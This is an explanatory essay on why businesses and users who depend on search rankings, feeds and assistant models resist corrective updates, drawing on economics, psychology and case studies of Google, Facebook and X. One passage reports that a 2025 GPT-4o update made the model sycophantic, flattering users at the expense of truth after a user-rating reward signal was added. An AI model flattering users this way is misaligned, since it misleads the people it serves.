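# Why ecosystems built on an AI system resist corrective updates to it

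## What counts as a corrective update, and who depends on the system?

Companies that run large AI systems keep changing them after people have come to rely on them. A search engine reorders its results, a social network changes which posts appear first, and a chatbot company retrains or replaces its model. Some of these changes fix a fault, such as spam in the results or a chatbot that flatters its users. Even a good fix affects people who had arranged their work or income around the old behaviour, and some of them object.

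The systems involved are ranking algorithms and assistant models. A ranking algorithm is software that determines which pages, posts, sellers or videos people see, and in what order. An assistant model is a general-purpose language model that people and businesses use through a chat product or an API, the interface through which other companies' software calls the model. A system's dependents are the people and organisations whose income, work or wellbeing relies on its current behaviour. Its ecosystem is those dependents plus the tools, firms and habits that have grown up around it.

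### How a ranking algorithm allocates attention

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its ranking code, which makes its feed a convenient example. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the stages. When a user opens the feed, the software gathers some 1,700 candidate posts and predicts how the user would react to each. It removes posts that are stale, already seen or flagged as unsafe, and mixes the rest with advertisements. The order comes from a score, which Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, write as

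S = Σ wₖ pₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability that the user will react in way k (such as with a like, reply or repost), and wₖ is the weight the company gives that reaction. In the 2023 version, a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5. The company can check the probabilities against what users do, but the weights are, in Li and Gao's words, "a judgment made by the platform". Most platform recommenders use a similar weighted sum, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022), and the score mixes value to the user with value to the content provider, the platform and society.

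Rank matters because attention falls off quickly down a list. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) reports a test on a site where customers look for professionals to hire. The company randomised the order of results so that a high position no longer indicated a better professional. The effect of position still dropped sharply over the first few results, then flattened out. The effect was much smaller than the company's earlier estimates from ordinary search logs, so part of the apparent advantage of a top position had come from the professionals who held it.

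The simplest way to change a ranking is to change the weights. Suppose a marketplace scores plumbers on two predictions: the chance of a quick reply (weight 3) and the chance of a job without complaints (weight 2). A fast but careless plumber, at 0.9 and 0.5, scores 3.7. A slow but careful one, at 0.3 and 0.8, scores 2.5. After finding that customers are unhappy with the work, the marketplace changes the weights to 1 and 4. The careful plumber now ranks first, with 3.5 to the careless one's 2.9, although neither has changed how they work. Real changes in weights can be as large. Li and Gao note that the weights X published in August 2026 cut the reply weight from 13.5 to 5.0, so a given chance of a reply now adds 63 percent less to a post's score.

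Google's search engine combines many signals, some about individual pages and some about whole sites. Several times a year, Google announces broad changes to its ranking systems, which it calls core updates. It also makes smaller updates without announcing them. Core updates don't target particular sites, and a site that falls in the rankings may take months to recover even after it improves.

Operators can also demote a page, seller or account, which means moving it lower in a ranking without removing it. Google can do this automatically to a site's other pages when it receives many valid copyright removal requests about the site. The effects of demotion are hard to predict. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan simulated a post spreading through a network. Cutting the chance that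 each user saw the post by 10 percent barely changed its reach, but cutting it by 20 percent reduced its reach tenfold. The exact figures depend on a simplified model, but they show that a small adjustment by the company can have a severe effect on the person who posted.

According to Google's *Manual actions report*, Google imposes a manual penalty when a human reviewer finds that pages break its spam policies. It ranks the pages lower or omits them from search results, and notifies the site's owner. The owner can then fix the problem and request a review, which usually takes days or weeks. Owners whose sites drop in a core update don't receive a finding they can respond to.

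### How an assistant is trained, adjusted and withdrawn

An assistant starts as a base model, a neural network trained on a very large body of text. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two further stages. The model is first fine-tuned on examples of good answers. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it writes answers, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things. Their relative weights shape the finished model's behaviour, so the company is judging what makes a reply good when it sets them.

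The effects are harder to contain, though. In April 2025 OpenAI combined several adjustments to its GPT-4o model that had each looked beneficial alone. Together they markedly increased the model's sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of truth or their interests. One adjustment added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the combined adjustments weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

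Retraining of this sort is routine, and OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT. Before a launch, the company runs automated tests, has experts try the model, checks safety and gives the new version to a small share of users. It has quicker tools for fixing problems after a launch. The April update reached all users on a Friday. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began a rollback to the earlier version, which took about a day.

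A new system prompt can change an AI system's behavior without retraining, but it may reach only some of those who depend on the system. Anthropic's *System prompts* states that its prompt updates apply to the company's own apps and not to its API, so a business that calls the same model through its own software sees no change.

An operator can also change a system's behavior by routing some messages to a different model from the one that would otherwise have answered. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (OpenAI, 2025) announced that ChatGPT would send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a slower reasoning model regardless of which model the user had picked, because such models followed safety guidelines more consistently in OpenAI's tests. In a statement that Willison (2025) reposted, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, added that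 the switch applies message by message and that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked. Users who don't ask may notice only a change in tone.

API customers have some protection from these changes. Operators offer them snapshots, which are dated versions of a model that stay fixed while they are available. Staying on a snapshot instead of moving to the latest version is called version pinning. This protection ends when the operator withdraws, or retires, the model, after which requests to it return an error. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models, and Claude Opus 4.5 is getting exactly 60, from the announcement on November 23, 2026 to retirement on January 22, 2027. OpenAI sets a minimum of six months for generally available models, "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline", though its schedule gives GPT-4.1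 users only three months.

### Three kinds of dependent

Publishers, sellers and creators depend on a system because it ranks them. They have put money and years into articles, stock, reviews and followers, and into learning what tends to rank well. They control little of this. The more a feed relies on prediction instead of on whom people follow, the less a following is worth, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay warns that an algorithm change "could wipe out a creator at any time". Income from such feeds is also uneven. On TikTok, the top fifth of an account's videos draw 76 percent of its views, according to a 2022 analysis that the essay cites, so a creator who stops getting occasional hits loses most of the audience.

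Firms that build products on a model have a different stake because they have written software and prompts around its behaviour, tested the combination, and in some cases paid to fine-tune their own version. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions along with the model they are based on, and from January 6, 2027 it will accept no new fine-tuning jobs on its self-serve platform. A firm with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 will lose it eight days later and will be unable to fine-tune a replacement on that platform. These firms' customers can depend on the model too. When Anthropic retired two Claude models in June 2026, the automation company Make had to warn its own customers, some of whom may never have dealt with Anthropic, that workflows using those models would fail unless they chose a replacement.

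The third group uses the system directly, for work or for company. It includes searchers and shoppers, but people who talk to an assistant every day have usually built up more around it, by forming working routines, learning what to expect from the model, and sometimes becoming attached to it. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, studied 61,846 posts on X from a campaign to keep GPT-4o and found that users valued what had formed through long use and doubted that a newer model could replace it. Because these posts come from people who joined a protest, they show what users can build up but not how many have done so.

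In all three groups, a dependent's stake shows up as a switching cost, which is what it must spend or give up to move to another system or version. One party can belong to several groups. A news site may need Google's traffic, sell a chatbot that runs on someone else's model, and have reporters who use an assistant all day.

### Which updates are corrective?

A corrective update is a change meant to remove a fault in a deployed system, rather than to raise revenue or cut costs. For AI assistants, the relevant kind is alignment-motivated retraining, which is further training to make a model's aims or conduct safer or more honest, whether or not users asked for it. Because the definition depends on the operator's purpose, which outsiders can rarely observe directly, people can dispute the label almost every time an operator uses it.

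The operator identifies the fault that an update corrects. When a page falls in a core update, Google (2019) tells its owner that the page does not "have anything wrong to fix" and that more deserving pages have moved ahead. This explanation places the fault in the earlier ranking. It may well be true, but it gives the owner no specific claim to contest.

Operators also have money at stake. Another essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that social media companies tune their feeds towards measures such as session length and return visits because these represent attention they can sell to advertisers. Money can also influence how companies run AI assistants. Fortune (2025) described GPT-5's router as choosing between weaker models that are cheaper to run and stronger, more expensive ones. OpenAI later used routing for conversations with people in distress. A user who suddenly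 gets an answer from a different model cannot easily tell whether the switch was meant to save money or to protect them.

The operator may also be wrong that an update is an improvement. OpenAI launched the April 2025 update because it had tested well and trial users liked it, although some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. An update can also fail to fix a real fault. Li and Gao rebuilt X's 2023 algorithm and simulated the spread of posts that link to low-credibility sources. Changing the algorithm's weights did little to reduce those posts' advantage in exposure and sometimes increased it. Holding back amplification until a post seemed likely to draw replies or quotes worked much better. This was only a simulation, though the results held up under 46 variations. It suggests that a company could announce a reweighting against misinformation in good faith and achieve nothing.

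Published code does not settle such disputes. Bekavac and Mayer found 13 places in X's live system where the public code relies on models, lists or settings the company has not released, and the parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. One visible line multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75, but X can override that number in production. An outsider can see that the adjustment exists, but not its current size or the reason for any change.

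An update counts as corrective if the operator named a specific fault at the time, there is independent evidence of that fault, and the people it was hurting are among the main beneficiaries. These criteria are a better basis for judging an update than the operator's motives, which are hard to establish and leave less of a public record. The operator may profit from a corrective update too. For example, removing spam keeps a search engine's users loyal, but that is no reason to doubt that the spam existed.

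The plumbing marketplace's new ranking weights would count as corrective if it had refund records showing that its top-ranked plumbers did worse work, and if customers and careful plumbers gained from the change. Careless plumbers would lose, but so would others. A software firm that sells automatic replies through the marketplace's API would lose its selling point, and a property manager who needs someone within the hour would get worse service. These losses don't count against the correction. But if the marketplace had begun, in the same week, to sell a badge that restores a plumber's old position, the verdict would have to be "mixed", even though the fault and the evidence would be the same.

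Real changes are harder to classify. OpenAI's rollback in April 2025 counts as corrective, since the company named the fault and users had seen it. OpenAI also clearly stated the fault behind its routing of sensitive conversations, and that change plausibly benefits some people, but the evidence in the announcement came from the company's own tests. Most retirements are not corrective. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones, and it concedes that users who value a particular model lose out. But a retirement can include a correction when the replacement is safer, and those who depend on the old model experience both as one event.

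### What would count as evidence

The central question is whether this kind of dependence will make it politically damaging to retrain widely deployed assistants for alignment reasons. A change is politically damaging if an operator or government that pushes it through against opposition loses revenue, support or freedom to act, or faces greater legal exposure.

Complaints alone are weak evidence, because almost any change to a popular product produces them. Stronger support for the worry comes from cases in which an update passed the test above, dependents opposed it, and the operator withdrew, weakened or postponed it because of their opposition. The support is stronger still if such cases become more frequent as the ecosystem grows. Cases in which the operator held firm and the dependents adapted or left without much effect count against the worry. So do reversals of faulty updates, because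 the objectors were correcting a mistake. The public record probably understates the effect of opposition, since a company that expects an outcry and quietly drops a planned correction leaves no trace in it.

The longer history of search engines and feeds is also only a partial guide to assistants. When one page drops in a ranking, another rises. Google's *How we update Search to improve your results* states, "Some content might do less well, but other content gains", and those who gain have a reason to defend the change. Retraining an assistant does not move competitors up in this way. Those who benefit may be users who never learn that the old model was misleading them, or people outside the conversation, and an operator under pressure cannot count on either group to speak up.

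## Why would dependents oppose a change that improves the system?

The careless plumber naturally objects when the plumbing marketplace corrects its ranking. It is less obvious why the plumber's loss should have more influence than the customers' larger gain. Economists, psychologists and political scientists have worked out most of the reasons, usually while studying subjects other than AI.

### Investments that are hard to move

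Suppose the careless plumber owns a van and has collected 400 reviews on the marketplace's site. The van is just as useful for customers found elsewhere, but the reviews are worth almost nothing off the site. In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics*, Williamson (2009) calls an asset specific if its owner can't put it to another use or offer it to another customer without losing some of its value. Before anyone invests, many buyers and sellers can compete for each other's business. Once a buyer and a seller have invested in specific assets, each has few alternatives, and they come to depend on each other. Some assets, such as skills people learn on the job, become specific only over time.

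Williamson expects parties in this position to protect themselves by signing long contracts or, in the extreme case, merging into one firm. Dependents of AI systems can rarely do either. A publisher, for example, can't sign a ten-year contract for its place in Google's results or buy Google. It also needs Google far more than Google needs any one publisher.

In *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2006) explain that customers face switching costs whenever purchases made at different times have to fit together, as a firm's prompts and tests have to fit the model it calls. These customers are in effect buying a stream of services, but their contracts often cover only the present. Sellers compete hard for new customers with generous terms, then recover the money once those customers are locked in. In the simplest models, the generous early terms fully compensate customers for the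 worse terms later. On that view, a creator who enjoyed years of free reach has already received some compensation for a later demotion. But Farrell and Klemperer think the outcome is usually worse than in these models, and a creator who joined after the generous period never received the early terms.

Switching costs also affect how people object. Wu draws on the economist Albert Hirschman, who in 1970 distinguished two responses to an organisation in decline, leaving it ("exit") and complaining ("voice"). Suppose an update costs a firm L dollars a month for T months, and moving to another system would cost S dollars and end the loss. The firm will leave if LT is greater than S. The most it can lose is therefore the smaller of LT and S, and reversing the update is worth that amount to the firm. A firm losing $1,000 a month for two years has $24,000 at stake if moving would cost $50,000,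 but only $3,000 if moving would cost $3,000.

High switching costs therefore give dependents more reason to complain, but they also make the complaints easier to ignore, since the operator knows that a dependent firm will probably stay. According to earlier research cited by Wu, users who can't take their data with them have less power to negotiate when a service changes. People in that position have good reason to look for allies with more leverage, such as courts, legislators and the press.

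### Losses weigh more than gains

People also tend to value what they have more than what they could get, which is called the endowment effect. In *The Endowment Effect, Loss Aversion, and Status Quo Bias*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991) describe an economist who bought Bordeaux for $10 a bottle and saw its auction price reach $200. He would neither sell a bottle at that price nor buy another. A common explanation is loss aversion, the tendency for losing something to hurt more than gaining it pleases.

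A related tendency, status quo bias, is a preference for leaving things as they are. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988), Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave students a series of decisions, such as how to invest an inheritance. Some students saw the options presented neutrally, while others read that one option was already in place. Extrapolating from the answers, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that if 50 percent of people chose an option when two were presented neutrally, 59 percent would choose it when it was the status quo.

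They found a similar pattern in the health plans of Harvard employees. Among those aged 32 to 41, 33 percent of people who had enrolled before 1980 were in the old Blue Cross plan, compared with 12 percent of people who enrolled in 1985 or 1986. Only about 3 percent of employees changed plans in a typical year. Some of this persistence was probably sensible, because long-standing members had doctors they didn't want to lose and comparing plans takes work. The gap between old and new members therefore reflects sensible reasons for staying as well as bias.

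New Coke is their best-known example, and the closest to an assistant update. In blind tests, even loyal Coke drinkers preferred the new recipe by a large margin. Once people knew which recipe they were drinking, the old one outsold the new one three to one. A company that asks users to choose between two unlabelled answers could make the same mistake, because the test doesn't tell them that one answer will replace something they are used to.

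### Who speaks up?

A correction can do more good than harm and still meet one-sided opposition. Suppose a search engine fixes a fault, which saves each of its 100 million users time worth 10 cents a month, or $10 million in total. The change also costs 2,000 sites $2,000 a month each, or $4 million in total, so the net gain is $6 million a month.

Suppose that speaking up costs $50 in time and trouble. A site that gets the correction reversed recovers the $50 in less than a day, but a user who succeeds in keeping the correction needs 500 months, or nearly 42 years. Only the sites speak up, so the operator hears 2,000 objections and nothing from the users who benefit.

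This wouldn't matter if bargaining cost nothing. Williamson recalls the economist Ronald Coase's argument that the parties would then reach an efficient deal whatever their starting rights. Each user could pay the sites 4 cents a month, which would cover the sites' losses and leave the user 6 cents better off. In practice, collecting 4 cents from a user would cost more than 4 cents.

Loss aversion makes the imbalance worse. If people feel losses more than two and a half times as strongly as equal gains, the sites' $4 million loss outweighs the users' $10 million gain, and the correction feels like a net harm. Psychologists have mostly studied loss aversion in individuals, so it probably applies better to a family running a recipe site than to a large publisher.

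The example leaves out that sites have a reason to stay silent too. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) pointed out that people who share an interest often fail to act on it. Each person benefits from a successful campaign whether or not they helped, and in a large group one person's help makes little difference. Suppose each complaint raises the chance of a reversal by one in 2,000. A site with $24,000 a year at stake then expects to gain only $12 from complaining, and it won't spend $50 to do so.

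The result changes if the losses are uneven. Suppose the 20 largest sites bear half of the total, so that each loses $100,000 a month, or $1.2 million a year. A complaint is then worth $600 to each of them, so they complain. The other 1,980 sites stay silent and benefit if the large sites' complaints succeed. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

Olson found many such small groups in American business lobbying. Of 421 trade associations in the metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members, and in almost half of all trade associations a handful of members paid nearly half the cost. Very large firms could act alone as a "group of one". He thought that small groups were strongest on narrow questions that mattered chiefly to their own industry, and that on broad national questions business as a whole had as much trouble organising as any other large group.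 A change to a ranking algorithm is usually a narrow question, at least until someone draws public attention to it.

Critics think Olson went too far. Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources, notes that his argument became known as the "zero contribution thesis". Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, recounts Ostrom's finding that people who deal with each other repeatedly and can communicate cooperate more than Olson's model allows. The tens of thousands of posts in the campaign to keep GPT-4o are also hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Olson. His book partly answers this by suggesting that people may ignore burdens below some threshold, which is why many vote for a party but never give it money. Posting with a hashtag takes about as little effort as voting, and it can win the approval of other campaigners, a personal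 reward of the kind that Olson thought could bring large groups to act.

Few people notice an improvement in search results worth 10 cents to them, and users have to notice a gain before they can post about it. This limits how much easy posting helps the winners from a correction, though in principle it should help them as much as the losers.

### How a fault acquires defenders

The fault itself can affect who objects to a correction, because dependents build on what a system does, including what it does badly. The software engineer Hyrum Wright noticed this while improving Google's core code, when even trivial changes broke distant programs. The resulting rule, Hyrum's law, which Feathers quotes in *Breaking and Mending Compatibility*, is that with enough users of an API, somebody will depend on every observable behaviour of the system, whatever is promised in the contract.

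The law rests on simple arithmetic. If each user independently has a probability q of relying on some quirk, the chance that at least one of n users relies on it is 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. For a quirk that one user in a million relies on, that chance is 0.1 percent with 1,000 users and over 99.99 percent with ten million.

Faults are observable behaviours too, so dependents can come to rely on them. If an assistant model opens every answer with a needless apology, a firm might write software that deletes the first sentence. When the operator trains the apology away, the software starts deleting part of the answer. An assistant has many behaviours that dependents could rely on in this way, because contracts say little about a model's tone or phrasing. Feathers warns that complaints can force developers to keep behaviour they would rather drop, and that this problem is not limited to software.

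Still, Hyrum's law implies only that somebody will depend on a fault. In the case above, the expected number is ten people out of ten million, and no operator would abandon a correction for so few. A fault becomes politically important when the group that relies on it is large or well organised. A selection effect makes this likely, because firms that profit from a fault grow faster than firms that don't.

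Suppose there are 100 sites of equal size, and a fault in the ranking lets ten of them grow by 5 percent a month while the other 90 stay as they are. The ten sites' share of revenue rises from 10 percent to 26 percent after two years and 54 percent after four, by which time each is more than ten times its original size. This can happen without anyone cheating, though in practice some firms will also learn to exploit the fault on purpose. If the operator now corrects the ranking, its largest dependents lose the most revenue, so they have the most reason to hire a lawyer or fund a trade association. Sites that would have done well under a fair ranking may have closed years ago, so they can't lobby for the correction.

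The numbers are invented, and the effect will be weak where a fault has little to do with a firm's income. Where the effect does occur, waiting makes the fault harder to correct. Something similar could happen among an assistant's users. If people who dislike flattery leave and people who enjoy it stay, a growing share of the remaining users will support it.

Operators may even help the defenders organise. Political scientists, notably Paul Pierson, have argued that public policies create groups that then fight to keep them. Olson's history of the American Farm Bureau is a good example. From 1914 the federal government helped pay for county agents, who taught farmers better methods. Many states would fund an agent only in counties where farmers had formed an association. In 1919 these associations combined into a national lobby, which had 466,000 members two years later. Membership fell to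 163,000 by 1933, and Olson thought the main reason was probably a new limit on how much the agents could do for the lobby. Membership recovered somewhat when the New Deal put the agents in charge of farm subsidies.

An operator that sets up a seller council or a developer forum, for good reasons, likewise helps its dependents organise. But corrections can also create people who defend them. When the government later had farmers elect committeemen to run the subsidy programme, the committeemen and their friends became a farm lobby that often opposed the Farm Bureau.

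Lock-in can also keep a faulty version in use after a better one exists. Hila summarises the economist Brian Arthur's account of increasing returns, in which a technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, because they learn to use it well, connect with each other and bring costs down. Suppose the old version of a model is worth 10 to a firm and the corrected one 14, and each version gains 1 in value for every ten firms that use it, since they share tools and advice. With 100 firms on the old version, staying is worth 20 to a firm and moving alone is worth about 14. No firm moves, although each would get 24 if they all moved together.

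Arthur wrote about competing technologies that nobody controlled, but the operator of a feed can move everyone to the new version on the same day. This solves the coordination problem, though people still bear the burden of moving. Version pinning brings the problem back because the old and new versions of a model compete for as long as the operator offers both.

### When resistance should be weak

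The same reasoning implies that many corrections should meet little opposition. Timing is the easiest factor to change. If the operator in the selection example had fixed its ranking after three months, the ten favoured sites would have held 11 percent of revenue, and none would have had long to build a business around the fault. For assistants, corrections may be easy only for a short time. Wu calculates that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for only 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it, and by then GPT-4o had users who would campaign for its return.

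Resistance should also be weak where dependents have a good alternative. A site that can replace its lost traffic for $40 has no reason to spend $50 on a complaint. Switching is easier if the alternative is familiar. In 1985, Harvard employees were offered a cheaper Blue Cross plan with the same free choice of doctors, and 466 people moved to it from the standard Blue Cross plan. No other plan had a net gain of more than 60 members that year. Samuelson and Zeckhauser also found that status quo bias was weaker in people who strongly preferred another option, so an update that is clearly better for a dependent should meet less inertia than one that is slightly better.

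The distribution of the benefits matters as much as their size. Suppose the $10 million a month goes to 50,000 people whom fraudulent sites had been cheating out of $200 each, instead of to 100 million people who save 10 cents each. Every beneficiary now has a reason to spend $50, provided they can see the harm. The operator would then hear from 50,000 victims as well as 2,000 sites, and the sites would have trouble defending themselves in public.

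Beneficiaries who each gain little can also act together if they already belong to an organisation. The members of a million-person consumer association together gain $100,000 a month from the original correction, and the association has staff who can write the letter. Olson observed that large groups often lobby through organisations that people join for other reasons. American doctors, for example, joined their medical association partly for its journals and its help with malpractice suits. When a correction changes a ranking, the sites that move up can also lobby for it, and if they gain the whole $4 million that the others lose, they have as much money at stake. However, they may not know in advance that they will gain, and a site can rally support more easily over income it has lost than over income it might gain.

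### When the objectors are right

Dependents may also oppose a change because it is a bad one, or because the operator handled it badly. A company under criticism has an interest in blaming habit or self-interest instead. Some campaigners in Wu's study doubted the replacement for GPT-4o and also questioned whether OpenAI's decisions were reasonable. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before it removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026, and it offered API customers no dated snapshot of the later versions. A user could object to the short notice or the lack of a snapshot even while thinking the new model safer.

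Williamson argues in his lecture that anyone who calls an existing arrangement inefficient must describe a feasible alternative that still brings a net gain after the costs of getting there. Suppose the correction worth $6 million a month forces dependents to redo $90 million of work because it arrives overnight. It would take 15 months to pay for itself. If six months' notice would cut the cost to $12 million, the correction would pay for itself two months after it took effect. Dependents who ask for the notice aren't resisting the correction, and they may know its true cost better than the operator does.

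To tell these explanations apart, an operator could borrow from the comparison between old and new members at Harvard and show both versions to people who have never used the system. If these newcomers also prefer the old version, the established users probably have a point about quality, but if they prefer the new one, habit, investment or lost income is a likelier explanation for the protest. The test fails for faults that people enjoy. Trial users liked the sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025, and newcomers might well have liked it too. For such faults, the operator needs evidence about results, such as whether the answers were true or the advice did harm.

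An objector who wants more notice, or a repair to a feature that the update broke, is making a different complaint from one who wants the fault back. Operators have a practical reason to tell these complaints apart because, as Feathers points out, developers usually learn from complaints that they have broken something.

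## How much do ranking changes hurt the businesses that rely on them?

A site owner who complains about an update may have lost anything from a few places in the results to the whole business. A lower rank makes a site less visible, which usually means fewer visitors and may lead to lower income and eventually job losses. Researchers have mostly measured visibility and visits, because outsiders can collect data on these, while few small companies publish their accounts. The evidence is also better for Facebook than for Google. Chiou and Tucker (2025) note in *Algorithms and Online News* that little empirical work exists on algorithms and the news industry. The one exception they name is a 2024 working paper by Calzada, Duch-Brown and Gil on changes to Google's algorithm.

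### Google's updates, from Florida to 2024

In mid-November 2003, Google changed its rankings so much that many shops vanished from the first pages of results a few weeks before Christmas. Users of a webmasters' forum named the update Florida. Search Engine Watch's *Florida Google Dance Resources* (2003) described the outcry as unprecedented. One San Francisco retailer fell from first place to 250th and stood to lose $20,000 in sales a month, according to MediaPost's *Google Changes Natural Search Ranker, Change Rankles Web Publishers*. Neil Moncrief, who sold very large shoes online, was also hurt. His shop had prospered until the apparent change at Google, according to Associated Press' *Big foot shoe salesman laments search-engine change* (2004).

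The $20,000 is an estimate of sales, not profit, and it came from the person who stood to lose those sales. Some of the customers the shop lost presumably bought from a competitor that had moved up in the rankings, so retailers as a group lost less than the retailers who complained.

For a few weeks, outsiders could check whether the results had improved. Daniel Brandt, a critic of Google, discovered that adding an excluded nonsense word to a search brought back what looked like the old ranking. Search Engine Watch's *Google Dance Syndrome Strikes Again* (2003) tried this with "laptop rentals". The old results were mostly firms that rented out laptops, and the new ones were mostly university pages about laptop programs for students. The new results were worse for anyone hoping to rent a laptop, so the businesses' complaint was justified for this search. Some marketers concluded that Google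 was pushing shops to buy advertisements, which Google denied. The losses didn't fit that theory well, because some advertisers lost their free rankings and some sites that had never advertised kept theirs. There were gains and losses among both large and small sites.

Google's vice president of engineering, Wayne Rosing, told MediaPost that testing showed a significant improvement for users, but conceded that the update had affected "a lot of good businesses as well as a lot of less reputable ones". At a conference in Chicago that December, the Google scientist Craig Nevill-Manning apologised for the "roller coaster" and acknowledged that such changes affect people's livelihoods. StepForth, a search marketing firm that quoted the apology, noted that many of the missing sites had already returned, though in lower positions. Others recovered after a few months, when Google softened some of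 the changes, according to a retrospective in Search Engine Journal. The total harm to a business depends on how long its losses last as well as how large they are. The San Francisco retailer would have lost $60,000 in sales over three months, but $240,000 over a year.

Google's Panda update of February 2011 was meant to demote content farms, which publish large numbers of cheap articles written to match popular searches. On February 25, site owners on the forum WebmasterWorld (2011) complained that Panda had demoted the wrong sites. One wrote that most content farms were doing better than before, and another that republished copies of their articles now ranked above the originals. These posts show how a correction can demote the wrong sites, but not how often Panda did so, since owners whose rankings hadn't changed had little reason to post.

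The same difficulty affects the helpful content update, which Google introduced in 2022 to demote pages written mainly to attract search traffic. Small independent publishers blamed the September 2023 version for heavy losses, and the complaints continued after a broader change in March and April 2024. Inquirer's *'Google is broken'* described online businesses that were considering layoffs or closure after that change. One was HouseFresh, an air purifier review site whose manager, Gisele Navarro, had to cut her staff drastically, according to a fuller version of the story in Solar Daily.

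Google estimated that the 2024 change removed 40 percent of low-quality, unoriginal content from its results, according to FOX41 Yakima's *Google's Helpful Content Update*. That estimate covers only the low-quality content, so even if it is right, the change could have hurt many good sites. For example, if 10,000 of 100,000 sites were junk, an update that demoted 90 percent of the junk and only 2 percent of the good sites would hit 9,000 junk sites and 1,800 good ones, so one in six of the demoted sites would be good. To find out how many good sites an update demotes, independent reviewers would have to rate a random sample of the sites that fell.

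### Facebook's changes in 2017 and 2018

On December 18, 2017, Facebook began demoting engagement bait, posts that urge people to like, share or comment so that the algorithm will show them more widely. On January 11, 2018, it announced that it would prioritize posts from friends and family over posts from publishers and businesses. Chiou and Tucker date the start of this second change to January 29.

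The friends-and-family change got most of the attention, and some of the reported losses were very large. Slate said in June 2018 that Facebook was sending it less than a fifth as many readers as a year or so earlier. But Slate's own chart, reproduced in *Facebook Friends?* (Gruen and Townes, 2018), shows its Facebook traffic falling from January 2017, a year before Facebook announced the change.

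The entertainment site Distractify had a similar history. Its traffic was 78 percent lower in January 2018 than a year earlier, and 84 percent lower in February, according to Digiday's *Viral publishers see sharp engagement drops on Facebook*. Most of this decline came before the new ranking, which took effect only at the end of January. If traffic was the same in January and February 2017, it fell from 22 percent of its old level to 16 percent between those months in 2018. This further loss of 27 percent is serious, but far smaller than the 84 percent drop over the full year.

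Chiou and Tucker tried to separate the effects of Facebook's changes from everything else that affects news traffic. They counted how many visitors Facebook and Twitter each sent to 136 news sites every month from October 2017 to March 2018. A big news story should raise referrals from both networks, while a change to Facebook's algorithm should mainly affect referrals from Facebook. They therefore estimated a ratio of ratios:

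(Facebook referrals after ÷ before) / (Twitter referrals after ÷ before)

If Facebook referrals fall from 1,000 to 700 a day while Twitter referrals fall from 200 to 180, Facebook keeps 0.7 of its referrals and Twitter keeps 0.9. Dividing 0.7 by 0.9 gives 0.78, so the algorithm change is estimated to have cut Facebook referrals by 22 percent, although they fell by 30 percent. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if referrals from the two networks would have followed the same trend without the change.

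For the demotion of engagement bait, the ratio was 0.86, a drop of 14 percent. Chiou and Tucker found no measurable effect from the friends-and-family change, which surprised them given the alarm in the press. Both estimates are imprecise. Based on their standard errors, the 95 percent range is from a 27 percent fall to a 1 percent rise for the engagement-bait change, and from a 19 percent fall to a 14 percent rise for the friends-and-family change, so the second change may still have caused a substantial loss.

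Facebook's referrals may also have already been declining for other reasons. Chiou and Tucker checked whether the two networks had been following the same trend by looking for a relative drop in Facebook referrals between October and November 2017, before either change. They found a drop of about 20 percent, which wasn't statistically significant but was larger than the one they attribute to the demotion of engagement bait.

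Gruen and Townes, who worked with Harvard's Shorenstein Center, compared traffic at eight nonprofit news publishers, including the investigative outlet ProPublica and the local education outlet Chalkbeat, in the three months before and after the January announcement. Facebook sent fewer visitors to five of the eight and more to the other three, with changes ranging from a 33 percent loss to a 54 percent gain. Total visitors rose at seven, though negligibly at one. One publisher lost a third of its Facebook visitors while its total audience grew by 13 percent.

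This study had no comparison group, and the publisher with the 54 percent gain owed its growth to a major news story on its subject. Still, the results suggest that the change was probably not a disaster for every publisher. Gruen and Townes suggest that readers, rather than the publishers' own pages, may have been sharing most of the nonprofits' articles, in which case a ranking that favoured posts from friends could have helped. Across the industry, however, losses grew over the year. The analytics firm Chartbeat measured a decline in Facebook traffic to publishers of 6 percent by mid-February and nearly 40 percent by October, according to Nieman Lab's *Yes, Facebook referral traffic crashed and burned* (2018).

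In *The institutional impacts of algorithmic distribution*, Bailo, Meese and Hurcombe (2021) collected 2,082,804 Facebook posts by 32 Australian news outlets from 2014 to 2020. They scored each outlet's reactions, comments and shares against its level in early 2017, leaving out the best and worst quarters of its posts so that a few viral hits wouldn't distort the averages. Engagement fell most steeply at "social news" outlets such as BuzzFeed Australia and Junkee, which had built their businesses around social media. Their score for reactions fell from 3.9 in January 2016 to about 1 in early 2017 and 0.18 in November 2020.

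These outlets had therefore lost about three quarters of their peak reactions well before the friends-and-family change, and Bailo and colleagues found no sudden collapse in engagement in early 2018. They say their data can't establish causes, but they suspect a mix of several Facebook updates and changes in users' habits, such as a move to private messaging and younger people's preference for other apps.

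### News on Facebook from 2021 to 2024

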